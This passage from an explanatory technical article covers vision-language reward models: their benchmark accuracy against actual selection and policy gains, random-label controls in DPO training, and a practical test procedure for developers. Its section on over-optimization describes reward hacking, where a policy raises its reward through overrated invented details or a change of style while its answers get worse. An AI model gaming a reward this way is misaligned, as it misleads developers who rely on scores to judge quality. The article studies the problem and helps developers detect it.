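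The baseline also matters. VL-RewardBench measured the gain over answering without selection, whereas the heads underperformed mainly against a vote among the policy's answers. A selector can improve on a single answer and still do worse than such a vote.

These explanations are compatible, and the first probably matters most. Testing the six general-purpose judges and the linear heads on the same candidate answers would show how much each explanation contributes. Until someone runs that test, a 20-point benchmark lead is a good reason to expect a model to select better answers, but two points is too small a lead to support that expectation.

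### What happens to a trained policy

Wang and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to label training data for a reasoning VLM, the base model of Skywork R1V2. They trained the VLM with mixed preference optimization (MPO). In its original form, MPO adds two losses to DPO's comparison of answers. One measures each answer's quality separately, and the other makes the chosen answer more probable.

They repeated the training with two ordinary VLMs as the reward model. All figures are percentages.

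| Reward model | Its VL-RewardBench accuracy | Policy's MathVista score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No MPO training | – | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 71.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.0 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 73.5 |

Of the three reward models, those with higher scores produced better policies. But the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and there is only one result for each reward model, on one benchmark. The weakest reward model, which scored near chance on VL-RewardBench's hard pairs, still produced 2.0 points of the 4.3-point gain. A run with randomly labelled pairs would show how much of those 2.0 points came from the labels.

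Skywork-VL Reward's training data included about 50,000 human comparisons of reasoning answers, and Skywork R1V, the policy's predecessor, generated about half of those answers directly. This also gave the reward model an advantage that its benchmark score doesn't measure. It may have done better partly because it had learned this model family's mistakes, as the retrained caption head had.

Li and colleagues included random labels when they trained their 2B policy with DPO. For each prompt, they paired either the answers the 8B head ranked highest and lowest, two answers the automatic checks had labelled, or two random answers.

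| Training pairs | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Words per caption | MathVista (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Chosen by the 8B head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 | 52.8 | 33.8 |
| Labelled by checks | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 | 54.2 | 34.6 |
| Random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 | 53.4 | 33.2 |

The reward model's pairs gave the best CHAIRs score, but they also made captions 7% shorter, and a shorter caption has fewer chances to include a false mention. Shorter captions don't automatically improve CHAIRi. On that metric, the checked pairs did best and the random pairs changed almost nothing. None of the changes on MathVista or MMMU is distinguishable from zero.

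Random pairs still lowered CHAIRs by 3.4 points, or 17 captions out of 500. Without that control, a developer might have attributed the whole 5.6-point fall to the reward model. The training was also so light that the policy hardly changed: DPO's loss starts at log 2 (about 0.69) and stayed between 0.64 and 0.68. Heavier training might reveal a real difference between the labels, but it would also give the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

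The same researchers found a similar pattern in image generation. A head trained on checked images picked a correct one from 12 candidates 5.4 points more often than random choice. But fine-tuning the generator on selected images did not clearly improve it more than fine-tuning it on randomly chosen ones. A reward model that selects well may therefore fail to improve a policy, at least with training this light.

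### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization happens when a policy keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse. A few bad answers that the reward model overrates are enough to cause it. Suppose that 49% of a policy's answers are good and score 2, and 49% are bad and score 1. The other 2% contain a vivid invented detail that resembles careful observation, so the reward model gives them a 3. Best-of-N then gives these results.

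| N | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answer is good (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.53 | 49 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 86 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 85 |
| 16 | 2.28 | 72 |
| 64 | 2.73 | 27 |

The reward model ranks nearly all pairs correctly and is very useful for choosing among four candidates. With 64, it mostly selects answers that it has mistakenly scored too high. The score still rises steadily as candidates are added, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the problem.

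Reinforcement learning can amplify the reward model's errors more than answer selection does, because it trains the policy to produce overrated answers more often. These answers may grow from 2% of the policy's output to nearly all of it. The KL penalty slows this shift, but it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones.

Li and colleagues cite several text-only studies of the effect, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). That study used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for smaller ones. As a policy was optimized harder against a small model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell.

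Higher reward scores have come with worse answers in at least one measured multimodal case. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, using the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers lowered the policy's MM-Vet score by 3.5 points. The test doesn't show whether a smaller N would have helped, as in the table above, or whether this reward model ranked the policy's answers badly from the start. GPT-4o's curve on EMMA rises and then falls, as expected, but the fall may be noise.

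Two answers published with Skywork-VL Reward show how a policy might gain reward through style alone. Both correctly give the area of a sector as π/4, but one scores 5.86 and the other −15.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the second answer's repeated use of "wait", although the first also includes several rechecks. A user may well prefer the tidier answer. But if a change in style can raise the reward by about 21 points without making any more answers correct, training will strongly favor that change, and the policy may lose useful checks along with the repetition.

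### Testing a reward model on your own policy

A few hundred prompts are enough for a useful test, provided that somebody can establish which answers are good without asking the reward model.

1. Sample 16 answers per prompt from the policy, with the settings planned for actual use, and add one greedy answer. Check them all with a program or by hand. If hand-checking everything costs too much, check only the answers that the methods in steps 2 and 3 would choose, plus a random one for each prompt.
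2. Measure the alternatives: the greedy answer, a random choice, the shortest answer, and a vote where answers are comparable. If the selector is a general-purpose VLM, have it answer the prompts itself too. For a trained reward model, include the same VLM before reward training.
3. Score the 16 answers and find the accuracy for smaller N without sampling again. If rank 1 is the highest score, the answer at rank r wins a random group of N with probability C(16 − r, N − 1) / C(16, N). Stop adding candidates where checked quality levels off, even if the average score is still rising.
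4. Read the wrong answers with the highest scores. These are the ones a policy will learn to imitate. Check whether they share a length, a style or a kind of invented detail.
5. Before a long training run, do a short one with the reward model's labels and another with random labels on the same prompts. Compare both with the untrained policy, using a measure that played no part in training the reward model.
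6. During the long run, check a fixed number of fresh answers at regular intervals, and record their length as well as their score. If the reward rises through two or three checks while quality stays flat or falls, go back to the best earlier version of the policy.

A small lead is not enough reason to choose one selector over another. If two selectors differ in correctness on 100 of 500 prompts, a lead of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance.

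If the reward model fails the test, the developer can train it further on the checked answers, pairing good and bad answers to the same prompt, and then repeat the test on new prompts. After a long training run the policy will make different mistakes, so the reward model will need new pairs.
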